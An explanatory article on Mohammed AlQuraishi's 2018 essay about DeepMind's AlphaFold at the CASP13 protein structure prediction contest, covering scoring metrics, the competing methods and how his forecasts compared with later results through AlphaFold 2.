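# Mohammed AlQuraishi's 2018 essay "AlphaFold @ CASP13: What just happened?" and how its forecasts held up

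## Protein structure prediction before DeepMind entered the contest

In December 2018 Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School, published a long blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13: "What just happened?"*, about the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). In this blind test, held every two years, research groups try to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had just entered for the first time and finished first in the category for the hardest proteins with a system called AlphaFold. AlQuraishi estimated how big the advance was, guessed when the problem might be solved, and asked why an outsider had beaten both the academic groups and the drug companies. His *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), a peer-reviewed version published as a letter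 to the editor in *Bioinformatics*, omits the remarks on academia and the drug industry.

### Sequence and structure

A protein starts out as a chain of amino acids, which biochemists call residues once they are in the chain. Amino acids come in 20 kinds, so one can write a protein's sequence as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. In the cell the chain folds up, mostly by plain physics. For instance, residues that don't mix well with water tend to end up on the inside, and those that do tend to end up on the surface. Most proteins settle into roughly one shape. A protein's structure is that shape, meaning the position of each residue relative to all the others.

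A protein's structure largely determines what it does. Structure also matters to drug makers, because many drugs work by blocking one particular protein, and knowing that protein's shape helps a great deal. AlQuraishi gave both reasons in a podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *SED 813 Transcript* (2019), where he also explained why structures are hard to determine by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the standard method, a laboratory has to make the protein, purify it, get it to crystallize, and then work out the structure from the pattern that X-rays make as they pass through the crystal. Growing the crystal is the hard part and takes a lot of trial and error. Determining a structure takes months to years and costs very roughly $50,000 on average, though a laboratory could spend millions on some proteins and get nothing.

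Even a good crystal doesn't guarantee that researchers can determine a protein's structure. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) mention a receptor that their own group failed to solve for almost a decade despite having X-ray data.

Sequences, on the other hand, take little extra work to obtain once a genome has been read. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2016), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, counted 106,000 known structures against 55 million known sequences in December 2015, or about one structure for every 500 sequences. A program that could predict a protein's structure from its sequence would close that gap.

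### How CASP works

In the early 1990s several groups thought they had a program that could predict protein structures. Their methods then did badly on real problems, and some of the successes turned out to be what Lupas and colleagues call "postdiction": the predictors already knew the answer. AlQuraishi doesn't think this was fraud. People who know the right shape can steer towards it without meaning to. John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues set up CASP in 1994 to make that impossible.

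*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules at CASP12 in 2016. Experimental laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, and the organisers release only the sequences. Fully automatic programs, known as servers, get three days to return a model. Teams that add human judgement usually get up to three weeks. A group may send at most five models for each target and must mark the one it trusts most as "model 1". Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, and they see only group numbers, not names, until they have reported their conclusions. Ninety-six research groups from 19 countries took part in CASP12.

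CASP classes a target as template-based modeling (TBM) when a sequence search finds a related protein of known structure that the modeller can start from, and as free modeling (FM) when the search finds nothing usable. Targets that fall in between get the label TBM/FM. The essay is mostly about FM.

### GDT_TS and GDT_HA

To score a model, the assessors lay it over the experimental structure and measure how far each residue's central carbon atom is from where it should be. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre. If P*x* is the percentage of residues that land within *x* Å of their true positions, the two scores, as McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022), in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, define them, are:

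GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

GDT_HA = (P0.5 + P1 + P2 + P4) / 4

A model of a made-up ten-residue protein might misplace the residues by 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.5, 1.8, 3.0, 3.5, 6.0 and 12.0 Å.

| Cutoff | Residues within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Å | 2 | 20 |
| 1 Å | 4 | 40 |
| 2 Å | 6 | 60 |
| 4 Å | 8 | 80 |
| 8 Å | 9 | 90 |

GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. GDT_HA is (20 + 40 + 60 + 80) / 4 = 50. It's the same model both times, and GDT_HA is lower only because it swaps the forgiving 8 Å cutoff for a strict one of 0.5 Å. (The example uses a single overlay. Real scoring software looks for the best overlay at each cutoff separately, by a procedure that *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* sets out.)

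The older measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared error. For this model it is about 4.6 Å. If the last residue moves from 12 Å off to 24 Å off, RMSD rises to 8.0 Å, although nine tenths of the model hasn't changed, while both GDT scores stay the same. CASP therefore prefers GDT for models that are partly right.

Lupas and colleagues treat a GDT_TS of about 20 as essentially random, about 50 as the right overall fold, and about 70 as right both overall and locally. Above 80, the details start to be correct too. They consider a model as good as an experiment at 95, whereas the threshold on CASP's website is 90. A perfect 100 is very unlikely because the experimental structures also contain errors.

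### The flat years

Predictors did poorly in the early contests. After the second, in 1996, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Results then improved fairly quickly for proteins with known relatives, largely because better search tools found more distant relatives.

For FM targets, the main approach came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Its software, Rosetta, collects short fragments from known structures that resemble stretches of the target's sequence. It then repeatedly swaps fragments in and out, searching for a combination with low energy according to an approximate physical formula. This worked reasonably well up to about 100 residues, but longer chains have too many possible shapes to search.

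AlQuraishi described ten years of "almost absolute stagnation" in CASP in the essay, then softened this to "relative stagnation" in the 2019 letter. The softer wording is more accurate. Moult and colleagues agree that free modelling was "largely stuck for the last decade", but CASP's organisers also point to sustained progress on small proteins of 120 residues or fewer.

### From an alignment to a fold

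An old idea ended the stagnation once there was enough data to use it. A human protein usually has related proteins in thousands of other species, with somewhat different sequences but nearly the same shape. Lining up those sequences position by position produces a multiple sequence alignment (MSA).

Some pairs of columns in an MSA change together. If two residues touch in the folded protein and one mutates from small to large, they clash, and the protein works better if the other mutates to a smaller one. Such matched changes accumulate over evolutionary time, a pattern called co-evolution. A program can use this pattern to infer that two positions that vary together are probably close in space.

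For some twenty years this hardly worked, and around 80% of the predicted contacts were false. Moult and colleagues blame a basic statistical error. If residue A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, even if they are far apart. In a made-up example, if A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C will correlate at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without touching. A program that ranks pairs by raw correlation will report a contact between them. Subtracting the correlation that runs through B corrects the error, here leaving 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. From about 2010, several groups adapted methods from statistics and physics that do this for all pairs of positions at once.

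The output is a contact map, a square grid with a mark for each pair of residues that probably lie within 8 Å of each other. Researchers can give these pairs to a program that searches for a chain shape that brings as many of them as possible close together, or add them as extra constraints in Rosetta or a similar program to narrow its search.

The statistical methods needed many related sequences. AlQuraishi wrote in the 2019 letter that alignments often contain between 100,000 and a million sequences. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, put the minimum at several hundred suitable ones. By either figure, the methods could not help with a protein that had few known relatives.

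### CASP11, CASP12 and the first deep networks

At CASP11, in 2014, the new methods succeeded on two FM targets, producing models that Moult and colleagues rated well beyond earlier FM successes in both protein size and accuracy. One target, T0806, had 256 residues, far beyond the usual range for FM. Baker's group came within 3.6 Å RMSD using predicted contacts, according to Wuyun, while a model its server made without them was 11.6 Å off. Few other targets had alignments deep enough for the methods to work. In *Assessment of CASP11 contact-assisted predictions*, Kinch, Li and colleagues found that predicted contacts helped little overall. They also found that models of most targets improved significantly when the organisers supplied correct contacts, so the folding programs could use good contacts but did not have enough of them.

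Contact prediction improved sharply in the two years between CASP11 and CASP12. CASP scores each group's most confident predictions, one for every five residues in the protein, and counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain. For a protein of 200 residues, that means 40 predictions. The best group at CASP11 would have got about 11 of them right (27%), and the best at CASP12 about 19 (47%). According to CASP, 26 methods at CASP12 beat the best one from CASP11, so the improvement was not limited to a single laboratory.

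Predicted folds then improved. Moult and colleagues report that half of the 32 FM targets longer than 100 residues had a model scoring above 50 GDT_TS, which groups had almost never achieved before at that length. For the target with the deepest alignment (5,095 sequences), one model scored 80, while 20 server models averaged 39.

At about the same time, Jinbo Xu's group built what AlQuraishi regards as the first serious deep network for predicting contacts. It treats the contact map as an image. Real contacts form patterns, such as the stripe that two neighbouring strands produce, and a network trained on known structures can use the whole map to discard a stray signal or fill in a missing one.

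In the 2019 letter, AlQuraishi clarified that the best group at CASP12 made little use of deep learning and that Xu's method wasn't yet ready to affect the structures, though the essay can give the impression that these networks drove the gains that year. Kryshtafovych and colleagues likewise credit most of the CASP12 jump to the better statistics. Deep networks had a clear effect at CASP13, where the best contact precision reached 70%. A few weeks before those results came out, Xu posted a preprint describing a method that predicted distances between residues instead of yes-or-no contacts. Some in the field expected it to win.

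### AlQuraishi as a competitor

AlQuraishi himself competed at CASP13, entering the contest for the first time with a model that went against the trend. He also sat on a panel there about deep learning. He had studied computer engineering, biology, statistics and genetics, and years earlier had blogged about CASP10.

AlQuraishi objected that co-evolution describes families of proteins, so it has little to offer for a protein without relatives or for the effect of a single mutation. *End-to-End Differentiable Learning of Protein Structure* (AlQuraishi, 2019) proposed a recurrent geometric network (RGN) instead. The network reads the chain in both directions and outputs three angles for each residue. A geometric step then builds the backbone from these angles, one residue at a time. During training, a third step compares all the distances between atoms in the result with those in the true structure.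 The system is "end-to-end differentiable" because the error from this comparison flows back through all of it and adjusts every parameter together, whereas other groups tuned each stage of their software separately. The RGN's only input besides the sequence is a table of how often each amino acid occurs at each position in related proteins, which contains no information about pairs of positions.

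In retrospective tests on the FM targets of CASP7 to CASP12, the RGN matched or beat the best server every time. But the margins were small. At CASP12 its average error was 10.7 Å against the server's 11.0 Å, and either error means a poor model. This error was also the measure he had trained the network to minimise. On another standard score the RGN only ranked among the top five, and on TBM targets it trailed clearly, with an average error of 6.9 Å against 4.7 Å at CASP12. Its clear advantage was speed, since a trained RGN makes a prediction in milliseconds, while the usual software takes hours or days.

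The RGN did badly at CASP13. AlQuraishi suspected that the main reason was the large number of new sequences, which had made co-evolution more informative and left the RGN, which didn't use it, further behind. The RGN also got local angles physically wrong, so CASP's system automatically rejected his raw predictions, and he had to run them through a Rosetta routine that made them acceptable but altered them. One FM model had a good overall shape but scored only 34 GDT_TS because the local detail was off. AlQuraishi also hadn't had time to retrain the network on the latest two years of data.

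AlQuraishi admitted in the essay that he went into the meeting "feeling melancholy", two days after the raw results came out. He later told Software Engineering Daily that he was disappointed more because he hadn't won than because DeepMind had.

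## The essay's claim of two contests' progress in one

### The result at CASP13

DeepMind entered CASP13 as A7D, one of 98 groups. CASP's assessors split large proteins into domains, the parts of a chain that fold more or less independently, and score each domain separately. AlphaFold came first in free modeling (FM), and Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan came second. Zhang's group won template-based modeling (TBM), a result AlQuraishi added in the 2019 letter.

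The rankings add up z-scores. A group's z-score on a domain is the number of standard deviations by which its model beats the average model. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's full description of the system, gives AlphaFold a total of 52.8 in free modelling (FM), against 36.6 for the runner-up. AlphaFold used no templates, yet it came fourth in template-based modelling (TBM) when ranked on each group's first model, and first when ranked on the best of each group's five.

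Someone objected on CASP's forum that z-scores favour new methods. A new method that succeeds where everyone else fails gets a very high z-score, while a good template-based model gets a low one because many other groups will have built something similar. Zhang's group had the highest average GDT_TS over 112 domains of all kinds, at 71.7, and AlphaFold was third with 70.5.

The objection is fair for the overall ranking, but the FM result still stands because AlphaFold also led there on a simple count of good models. Senior and colleagues counted models with a TM-score of at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the overall shape matches. AlphaFold reached that score on 24 of the 43 domains in FM and TBM/FM, and the next best group reached it on 14. The FM assessors also picked the best models by eye, and AlphaFold had nearly twice as many of them as any other group.

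### How AlQuraishi measured the advance

AlQuraishi called AlphaFold's advance "roughly two CASPs in one (really ~1.8x)". For each contest, he averaged the GDT_TS over the FM targets for the group that CASP ranked first in FM. He then compared AlphaFold's gain over the CASP12 winner with the average gain per contest from CASP10 to CASP12.

AlQuraishi showed the averages only on a chart. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) read the chart as showing a rise from about 40 at CASP12 to about 58 at CASP13. If that 18-point gain was 1.8 times the usual one, the usual gain was about 10 points per contest.

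However, AlQuraishi also wrote that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 was "about equal in absolute magnitude" to AlphaFold's. He was making a point about publicity: an academic advance of the same size had produced few if any headlines. But the remark also reveals what went into the average. If the average gain is 1 unit, the two earlier gains must add up to 2. If one of them was about 1.8, the other was only about 0.2. In points, that gives:

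| Contest | Winner's mean GDT_TS in FM | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| CASP10 (2012) | about 20 | |
| CASP11 (2014) | about 22 | 2 |
| CASP12 (2016) | about 40 | 18 |
| CASP13 (2018) | about 58 | 18 |

The first two rows are calculated from AlQuraishi's statements and automatic-ally's reading of the chart, so they could easily be off by a few points. They do fit his statement that the curve "just barely" began to move at CASP11.

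The doubling depends on averaging one very good round with one very weak one. Measured against CASP12 alone, AlphaFold's gain only matched the previous one. A longer baseline makes the speedup look much larger. Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023), in *3 = 1 + 2*, use CASP's trend line for the hardest targets, which rose from about 27 in 1996 to about 32 in 2016, or half a point per contest. It then rose 33 points to about 65 at CASP13, which is 66 times the usual rate. CASP draws this line through the best model that any group submitted for each target, so its values aren't comparable with one group's average. Since the ratio can be anywhere from 1 to 66 depending on the baseline, "1.8x" is far too precise. AlQuraishi told readers to take his unit of "one CASP" with "a mountainful of salt", because it rested on so few contests.

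His other evidence is better because it needs no baseline. The runner-up at CASP13 improved by almost exactly the average gain per contest, and AlphaFold beat the runner-up by nearly the same amount. A lead of that size was very unusual for CASP. These results also suggest that without DeepMind, CASP13 would have been a good round but slower than CASP12.

Among other caveats, AlQuraishi noted that the difficulty of FM targets varies between contests, which could produce a gain or hide one. Moult and colleagues later found only very small differences in average difficulty over the three most recent contests. That supports the comparison of CASP13 with CASP12, but it doesn't cover CASP10, where his baseline starts. CASP10 is also a problem because the group that CASP ranked first there didn't have the highest mean GDT_TS. Starting from the highest mean instead would make the average gain smaller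 and AlphaFold's ratio larger.

The progress also looks less impressive on GDT_HA, the stricter score. By automatic-ally's reading, the winner's average rose from about 27 to about 40. That improvement is similar in proportion, but 40 is still far below the maximum of 100.

Finally, both scores average over the whole protein. A model of a 300-residue protein could be perfect except for ten residues, each 10 Å off, around the pocket where a drug would bind. Its GDT_TS would still be about 97, but it would be useless for designing the drug. Senior and colleagues agreed that AlphaFold's FM models could not yet be relied on for understanding hard structures in detail.

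In the 2019 letter AlQuraishi kept "roughly twice the recent rate of advance" but dropped the figure of 1.8 and the remark that the previous gain had been about as large as AlphaFold's. The letter's chart still shows the earlier jump. *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, by the FM assessors Abriata, Tamo and Dal Peraro (2019), describes a sizable improvement that built on the progress from CASP11 to CASP12.

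### How AlphaFold 1 worked

Like other co-evolution methods, AlphaFold 1 began by searching for related sequences and building an MSA. A deep neural network then took statistics from the MSA as input, including the strength of co-evolution between each pair of positions. Most methods at the time predicted whether two residues were in contact. AlphaFold's network instead divided distances from 2 to 22 Å into 64 equal bins and predicted the probability that each pair of residues fell in each bin. DeepMind called these predictions a "distogram", short for distance histogram.

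*Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, a set of slides by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, describes the network as having 220 blocks of layers and 21 million adjustable parameters. DeepMind trained it on about 29,400 protein domains of known structure, very little data by the standards of image recognition. To get more out of this data, the team trained on squares of 64 by 64 residues cut at random offsets from each protein's distance map, so that one protein supplied thousands of different examples. Training on these smaller squares also saved memory.

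The next step turned the probabilities into a potential, a single number that is low when a candidate structure agrees with the predictions:

V = −Σ ln [ P(*d* | sequence, MSA) / P_ref(*d* | length) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of residues, and *d* is the distance between the two residues in the candidate structure. P is the network's probability for that distance. P_ref, the "reference state", is the probability of the same distance given almost no information about the protein. DeepMind got it from a smaller network that received the protein's length and the two residues' positions in the chain, but not the sequence (apart from whether a residue was glycine, the smallest amino acid). Because P is divided by P_ref, a distance improves the score only if the sequence makes it more likely than it would be in any protein of that length.

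Here is a made-up pair of residues that the network expects to find about 8 Å apart:

| Distance in the candidate | P | P_ref | P / P_ref | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Å | 0.200 | 0.01 | 20 | −3.0 |
| 12 Å | 0.020 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 Å | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.2 | +1.6 |

Moving the two residues from 16 Å apart to 8 Å apart lowers V by 4.6. Without the reference state, it would lower V by only 3.9. The correction makes the drop larger because 8 Å is an unusual distance for such a pair, so predicting it is more informative.

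A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs, which all constrain the structure at once. To find a structure that satisfies as many as possible, AlphaFold described the backbone by two angles per residue, or 200 numbers for this protein. From the angles it could calculate every position, then every distance, then V. DeepMind fitted a smooth curve through the bins, so the program could use calculus to find which way to turn each angle to lower V. It turned the angles slightly and repeated this for several hundred steps, until no small change helped, a procedure called gradient descent. The full potential had two more terms, one for the backbone angles that the network predicted and one from Rosetta to keep atoms from overlapping.

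Gradient descent can get stuck in a structure that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. DeepMind therefore ran it 5,000 times for each protein, mostly restarting from one of the 20 best structures so far with random changes to the angles, and kept the structure with the lowest V. Gradient descent had seemed poorly suited to protein folding because ordinary energy functions have so many of these traps. The review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that accurate predicted distances smooth them out.

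DeepMind hadn't planned to rely on repeated gradient descent. The team started CASP13 with a more conventional search that assembled fragments generated by a neural network. *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, a set of slides by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, reports that the team discovered midway through the contest that repeated gradient descent worked. They then switched to it for most of their main predictions. When Senior and colleagues later compared the two approaches over all the targets, gradient descent did better in every category. AlQuraishi thought the idea had been harder to reach than its simplicity suggested. The whole field, including DeepMind, was used to feeding predictions into a complicated folding program.

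AlQuraishi also pointed out that V is not an energy in the usual sense, because AlphaFold built a new one for each protein from its MSA, whereas Rosetta's energy function is meant to apply to any protein. V's lowest point is roughly the average fold of the protein's family. When a protein had few related sequences, AlphaFold had little to build V from and could do badly. Evans and colleagues list one easy TBM domain on which it lost 35 points of GDT_TS and a harder one on which it lost 38.

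### Xu's and Zhang's methods

Jinbo Xu of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago also predicted a probability distribution over distances, and AlQuraishi believed that the two teams had come to the idea independently. But they used the distributions differently. Xu's program, RaptorX, used the mean and variance of each distribution to set a lower and an upper bound, then passed the bounds to CNS, a program that experimenters use to build structures from measured distances. AlQuraishi had written in the essay that Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair, but he corrected this in the 2019 letter.

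This still loses information. Suppose the network predicts that two residues are either 6 Å or 14 Å apart, with equal probability. The mean is 10 Å and the standard deviation is 4 Å, so bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean would allow any distance from 6 to 14 Å, including 10 Å, even though its predicted probability is low. AlphaFold's potential would have low points at 6 and 14 Å, and the other pairs in the protein could determine which distance fits.

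Zhang's group did the reverse. It predicted only yes-or-no contacts but fed them into I-TASSER, a folding program that the group had refined for years and that could also use templates.

| | Zhang | Xu | AlphaFold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicts | Contacts | Distances | Distances |
| Passed to the folding step | Contacts | A lower and an upper bound | The whole distribution |
| Folding step | I-TASSER | CNS | Gradient descent |
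| Uses templates | Yes | No | No |

The two academic methods scored similarly. Xu's *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning* gives average GDT scores on 32 FM targets, counting the best of five models, of 45.3 for Zhang's server, 42.7 for RaptorX and 37.2 for Baker's server. RaptorX reached its score without fragments, an energy function or folding simulation, which shows how much the distances alone contributed. On older targets, Xu found that replacing contacts with distances raised the TM-score by 0.08 to 0.1.

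AlQuraishi used this comparison to explain why CASP13 seemed to make two contests' progress in one. Xu had the better predictions and Zhang had the better way of folding proteins from them, but each group kept its work private until the contest ended. He thought the field would normally have combined the two in time for CASP14. AlphaFold made both improvements at once, although it got around the folding problem with a better potential rather than a stronger folding program. The explanation is plausible, but nobody had built the combined system, and AlQuraishi called his account of where the field would have gone "highly speculative".

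### Half ideas, half engineering

Many people at CASP13 wondered whether DeepMind had won through scientific insight or through money and computers. AlQuraishi guessed, without offering a calculation, that about half of the improvement came from a few simple ideas and about half from the sophisticated engineering of the distance-predicting network. The ideas were predicting distances, using the whole distribution as a potential, and correcting it with a reference state.

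Later tests support some of this. When Senior and colleagues removed the distance potential, the average TM-score on their test proteins fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. But removing the reference state, which AlQuraishi had written "evidently had a large impact", reduced accuracy only slightly. The fine detail of the distributions also mattered less than one might expect, since the team could merge the 64 bins into as few as six before accuracy suffered.

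The engineering half looks weaker. If DeepMind's network had been much better than Xu's, it should also have predicted contacts better, since adding up the probabilities for distances below 8 Å gives a contact prediction. In their CASP13 slides, Evans and colleagues reported 44.7% precision for AlphaFold's long-range contacts on FM domains, counting as many predictions as the protein has residues. Xu's method, the best competitor, had the same precision with a much shallower network. Senior and colleagues later reported a lead for AlphaFold after recomputing the scores on a somewhat different set of targets. Contacts cover only short distances, so AlphaFold may have been more accurate at longer ones. Still, most of its advantage over Xu probably came from how it used the predicted distances.

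Engineering could also have helped in a way that comparing the finished networks wouldn't show. AlQuraishi argued that DeepMind was unlikely to have found its simple solution without the people and computers to try and discard many complicated ones first. If so, the ideas and the engineering aren't separate contributions, and it makes little sense to give each a percentage of the credit.

AlQuraishi left the fifty-fifty estimate out of the 2019 letter. He instead described the network's depth, its memory-saving techniques and DeepMind's skill in searching through possible designs, and wrote only that these "likely contributed substantially". He was also more careful about what was new. He cited 2012 work in which Xu and a colleague had already derived a protein-specific potential from predicted distances, and credited AlphaFold with making the idea perform well. But he now singled out the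 learned reference state as an innovation, a few months before DeepMind's own tests showed that it added little.

Because he estimated that half of the gain came from simple ideas, AlQuraishi concluded in the essay that academic groups should be able to improve substantially "in fairly short order". They did, and by January 2020 Baker's laboratory had published trRosetta, which predicts the relative orientation of two residues as well as their distance. According to *AlphaFold*, a post on the blog of Foldit, a protein-folding game with ties to that laboratory, trRosetta produced more accurate models than AlphaFold's approach on a set of CASP targets.

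## The scientific forecasts and their outcomes, 2018 to 2026

### When the overall fold would be solved

AlQuraishi's main forecast was about free modeling (FM). He wrote that if the trend, including AlphaFold's gain, continued, the mean GDT_TS would reach about 85 "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", and one could call the overall fold solved. But he added that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Later in the essay, and in the 2019 letter, he estimated about five years. Either way, the last contest within the period was CASP15, in 2022.

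The forecast roughly matches his chart. The winner's average score rose from about 20 at CASP10 to about 58 at CASP13, or nearly 13 points per contest. Two more gains of that size would bring it to about 83.

DeepMind reached the forecast level one contest early, at CASP14 in 2020. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its new system, AlphaFold 2, had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and a mean of 88.0 across all targets, including easy ones. For FM targets alone, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives a median of 87. The figure most comparable to the forecast is a mean of 84.6 over the 38 hardest targets (23 FM and 15 TBM/FM), from *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021). The mean for FM alone is probably a little lower, because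 AlphaFold 2 did better on the TBM/FM targets.

So by the essay's measure AlphaFold 2 only just reached the threshold, although some of its low scores weren't really errors. One was for a target whose structure a laboratory had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives less direct evidence than crystallography. Jumper and colleagues report that when other researchers reanalysed the data, the revised structure matched AlphaFold 2's model with a GDT_TS of 89. Another low score was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum, whose shape depends on neighbouring copies of the protein. CASP hadn't told the predictors about those copies.

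AlphaFold 2 also beat the other groups on nearly every target. AlQuraishi counted 88 wins on 97 targets, and Moult and colleagues found only four on which another group scored higher. The two counts agree if one leaves out five targets for which DeepMind submitted nothing.

| Measure at CASP14 | AlphaFold 2 | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Mean GDT_TS, 38 hardest targets | 84.6 | 66.5 (best first model from any other group) |
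| Mean TM-score, 23 FM targets | 0.84 | 0.61 (Baker's group) |
| Mean side-chain score, seven hard targets with sharp experimental data | 62.6 | 29.8 (next best group on each) |

The first and last rows come from Kinch and colleagues, and the middle row from the review *Protein Structure Prediction*. The 66.5 overstates how well any one of the other groups did, because it averages the best of their models for each target, and no single group had all of them. At CASP13 the top models had averaged 62. To reach 85 by CASP15, the rest of the field would have needed 18.5 more points in two years, about as much as the gain from AlphaFold 1. The forecast would therefore probably have failed without DeepMind. Nobody can check this, because from 2021 other groups could build on DeepMind's published method. In fairness to AlQuraishi, the trend he was extending already included AlphaFold.

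### AlQuraishi's own verdict

In his follow-up post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi responded to people on Twitter who were quoting the essay to show that he had predicted correctly. "I most certainly had not!" he wrote. He had expected the median error to fall to 4 Å by 2022, but it was already 1.6 Å in 2020. He had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, and thought he might even have said that they would require physical simulation. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was about 80.

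None of these expectations appears in the 2018 text. AlQuraishi pointed out that he had never written down the one about scores above 90. He also remembered the forecast as a median between 70 and 90, which is much looser than a mean of about 85. In the essay itself, he named a threshold and a date, and DeepMind met the threshold in half the time. He was much further off about the fine detail, but he gave no date for it.

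### "A DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once"

AlQuraishi thought people came away from CASP13 a bit too optimistic. He argued that DeepMind's debut was a one-time event and that its excellent engineering might not produce the same gain again.

CASP14 brought a larger gain than CASP13. Bouatta and colleagues give the best median GDT_TS in free modelling as about 40 at CASP12, 58.9 at CASP13 and 87 at CASP14, so DeepMind's first entry added about 19 points and its second about 28. The warning made sense if DeepMind was going to keep refining AlphaFold 1, but the team replaced it with a system that Jumper and colleagues call "entirely different".

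Progress on single proteins did level off later, for a different reason. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, CASP's overview of its 2024 contest, reports no significant change in accuracy, because predictions for most proteins already agree with experiments about as well as experimental error allows.

### Whether the solution would need new concepts

AlQuraishi was ambivalent in the essay about where a solution would come from. He wrote that continuing the trend would need conceptual breakthroughs, but later in the essay he wrote that a solution "may come primarily from better engineering". In the 2019 letter he said breakthroughs would almost certainly be needed to predict a structure from a single sequence. For protein families, he now thought the growing number of known sequences made some improvement almost certain even without new methods.

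AlphaFold 2 differs from AlphaFold 1 at nearly every step. AlphaFold 1 reduced the MSA to statistics about pairs of positions before passing it to its main network. AlphaFold 2's network takes the aligned sequences themselves as input, so it can pick up patterns that involve three or more positions and learn to ignore sequences that don't belong.

The network does this with attention, a technique from machine translation. Every item, such as a residue in one of the sequences, gets three lists of numbers: a query *q* (roughly, what information would be useful to it), a key *k* (what kind of item it is) and a value *v* (the information it can pass on). Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that item *i* gives to item *j* is:

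weight = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ*)

The sum runs over all the items. If the products for three items are 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two about 11% each. Item *i* then takes the weighted average of the values. The network learns the queries and keys in training, and so learns which parts of the alignment are relevant to each other.

AlphaFold 2 also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of residues, and the two tables repeatedly update each other. Updates to the pair table take geometry into account. If residues A and B are 5 Å apart and B and C are 6 Å apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 1 could predict distances that broke this rule, and relied on gradient descent to find a compromise. AlphaFold 2 updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the pairs that its two residues form with a third.

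Finally, a structure module turns the tables into atomic positions. According to the review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, the module treats each residue as a small rigid body that it can shift and rotate freely. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once. The result goes back through the network several times for refinement. The system is end-to-end differentiable, like AlQuraishi's RGN. He felt "justified in taking some credit" for that idea, although AlphaFold 2 implements it very differently.

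One could call all this engineering, since attention and end-to-end training both existed by 2018. The work also involved plenty of ordinary engineering. For example, parts of one CASP14 target, a viral enzyme of 2,180 residues, came out unfolded because DeepMind had trained the network on stretches of only 256 residues. The team first patched the prediction by hand, which raised the average score of the enzyme's nine domains from 76.7 to 85.4. They then trained the network further on stretches of 384 residues, and the average reached 86.5 with no patching.

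But the results of other groups suggest that engineering alone wouldn't have been enough. The Chinese company Tencent entered CASP14 with tFold, a distance-predicting network with 600 blocks to AlphaFold 1's 220, but its developers found that the extra depth helped only slightly. CASP's organisers had expected that reaching atomic accuracy would require physical simulation, and had run a separate category for such refinement since 2008. Moult and colleagues concluded that this assumption was apparently wrong, because no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly. AlQuraishi was right in the essay that the trend needed new ideas, but the remark about engineering has held up less well.

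### The "half CASP" and quick academic gains

AlQuraishi forecast that combining Xu's predicted distances with a strong folding program like Zhang's would yield another "half CASP" of progress, and that academic groups could match much of AlphaFold's gain fairly quickly.

The quick gains began with Baker's trRosetta. On 31 FM targets from CASP13, its average TM-score was 0.625, against 0.587 for the top human group, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. This test was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than a blind one. In the blind test at CASP14, Moult and colleagues found that other groups had clearly passed AlphaFold 1's level and that automatic servers, some of them public, had roughly reached it.

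The leading academic methods at CASP14 were also the kind of combination AlQuraishi had described. Baker's group fed predicted distances and orientations into Rosetta, and Zhang's group fed them into new versions of I-TASSER and its sister program QUARK. The best models from groups other than DeepMind averaged 4.5 points more than the best models at CASP13, or nearly half a CASP by the essay's yardstick of about 10 points per contest.

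AlQuraishi got the direction and rough size of the change right, but the match is partly luck. The 4.5 points compare the best models from many groups, whereas his benchmark used one group's average. The methods also had improvements other than the combination, including the predicted orientations and large new collections of sequences from soil, water and other environmental samples.

### Prediction from a single sequence

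AlQuraishi was most pessimistic about the problem he worked on, which was predicting the structure of an individual sequence, such as a newly designed or mutated protein, without relying on co-evolution. He saw no real progress on this at CASP13 and wrote that a solution could "just as well be 20 years out".

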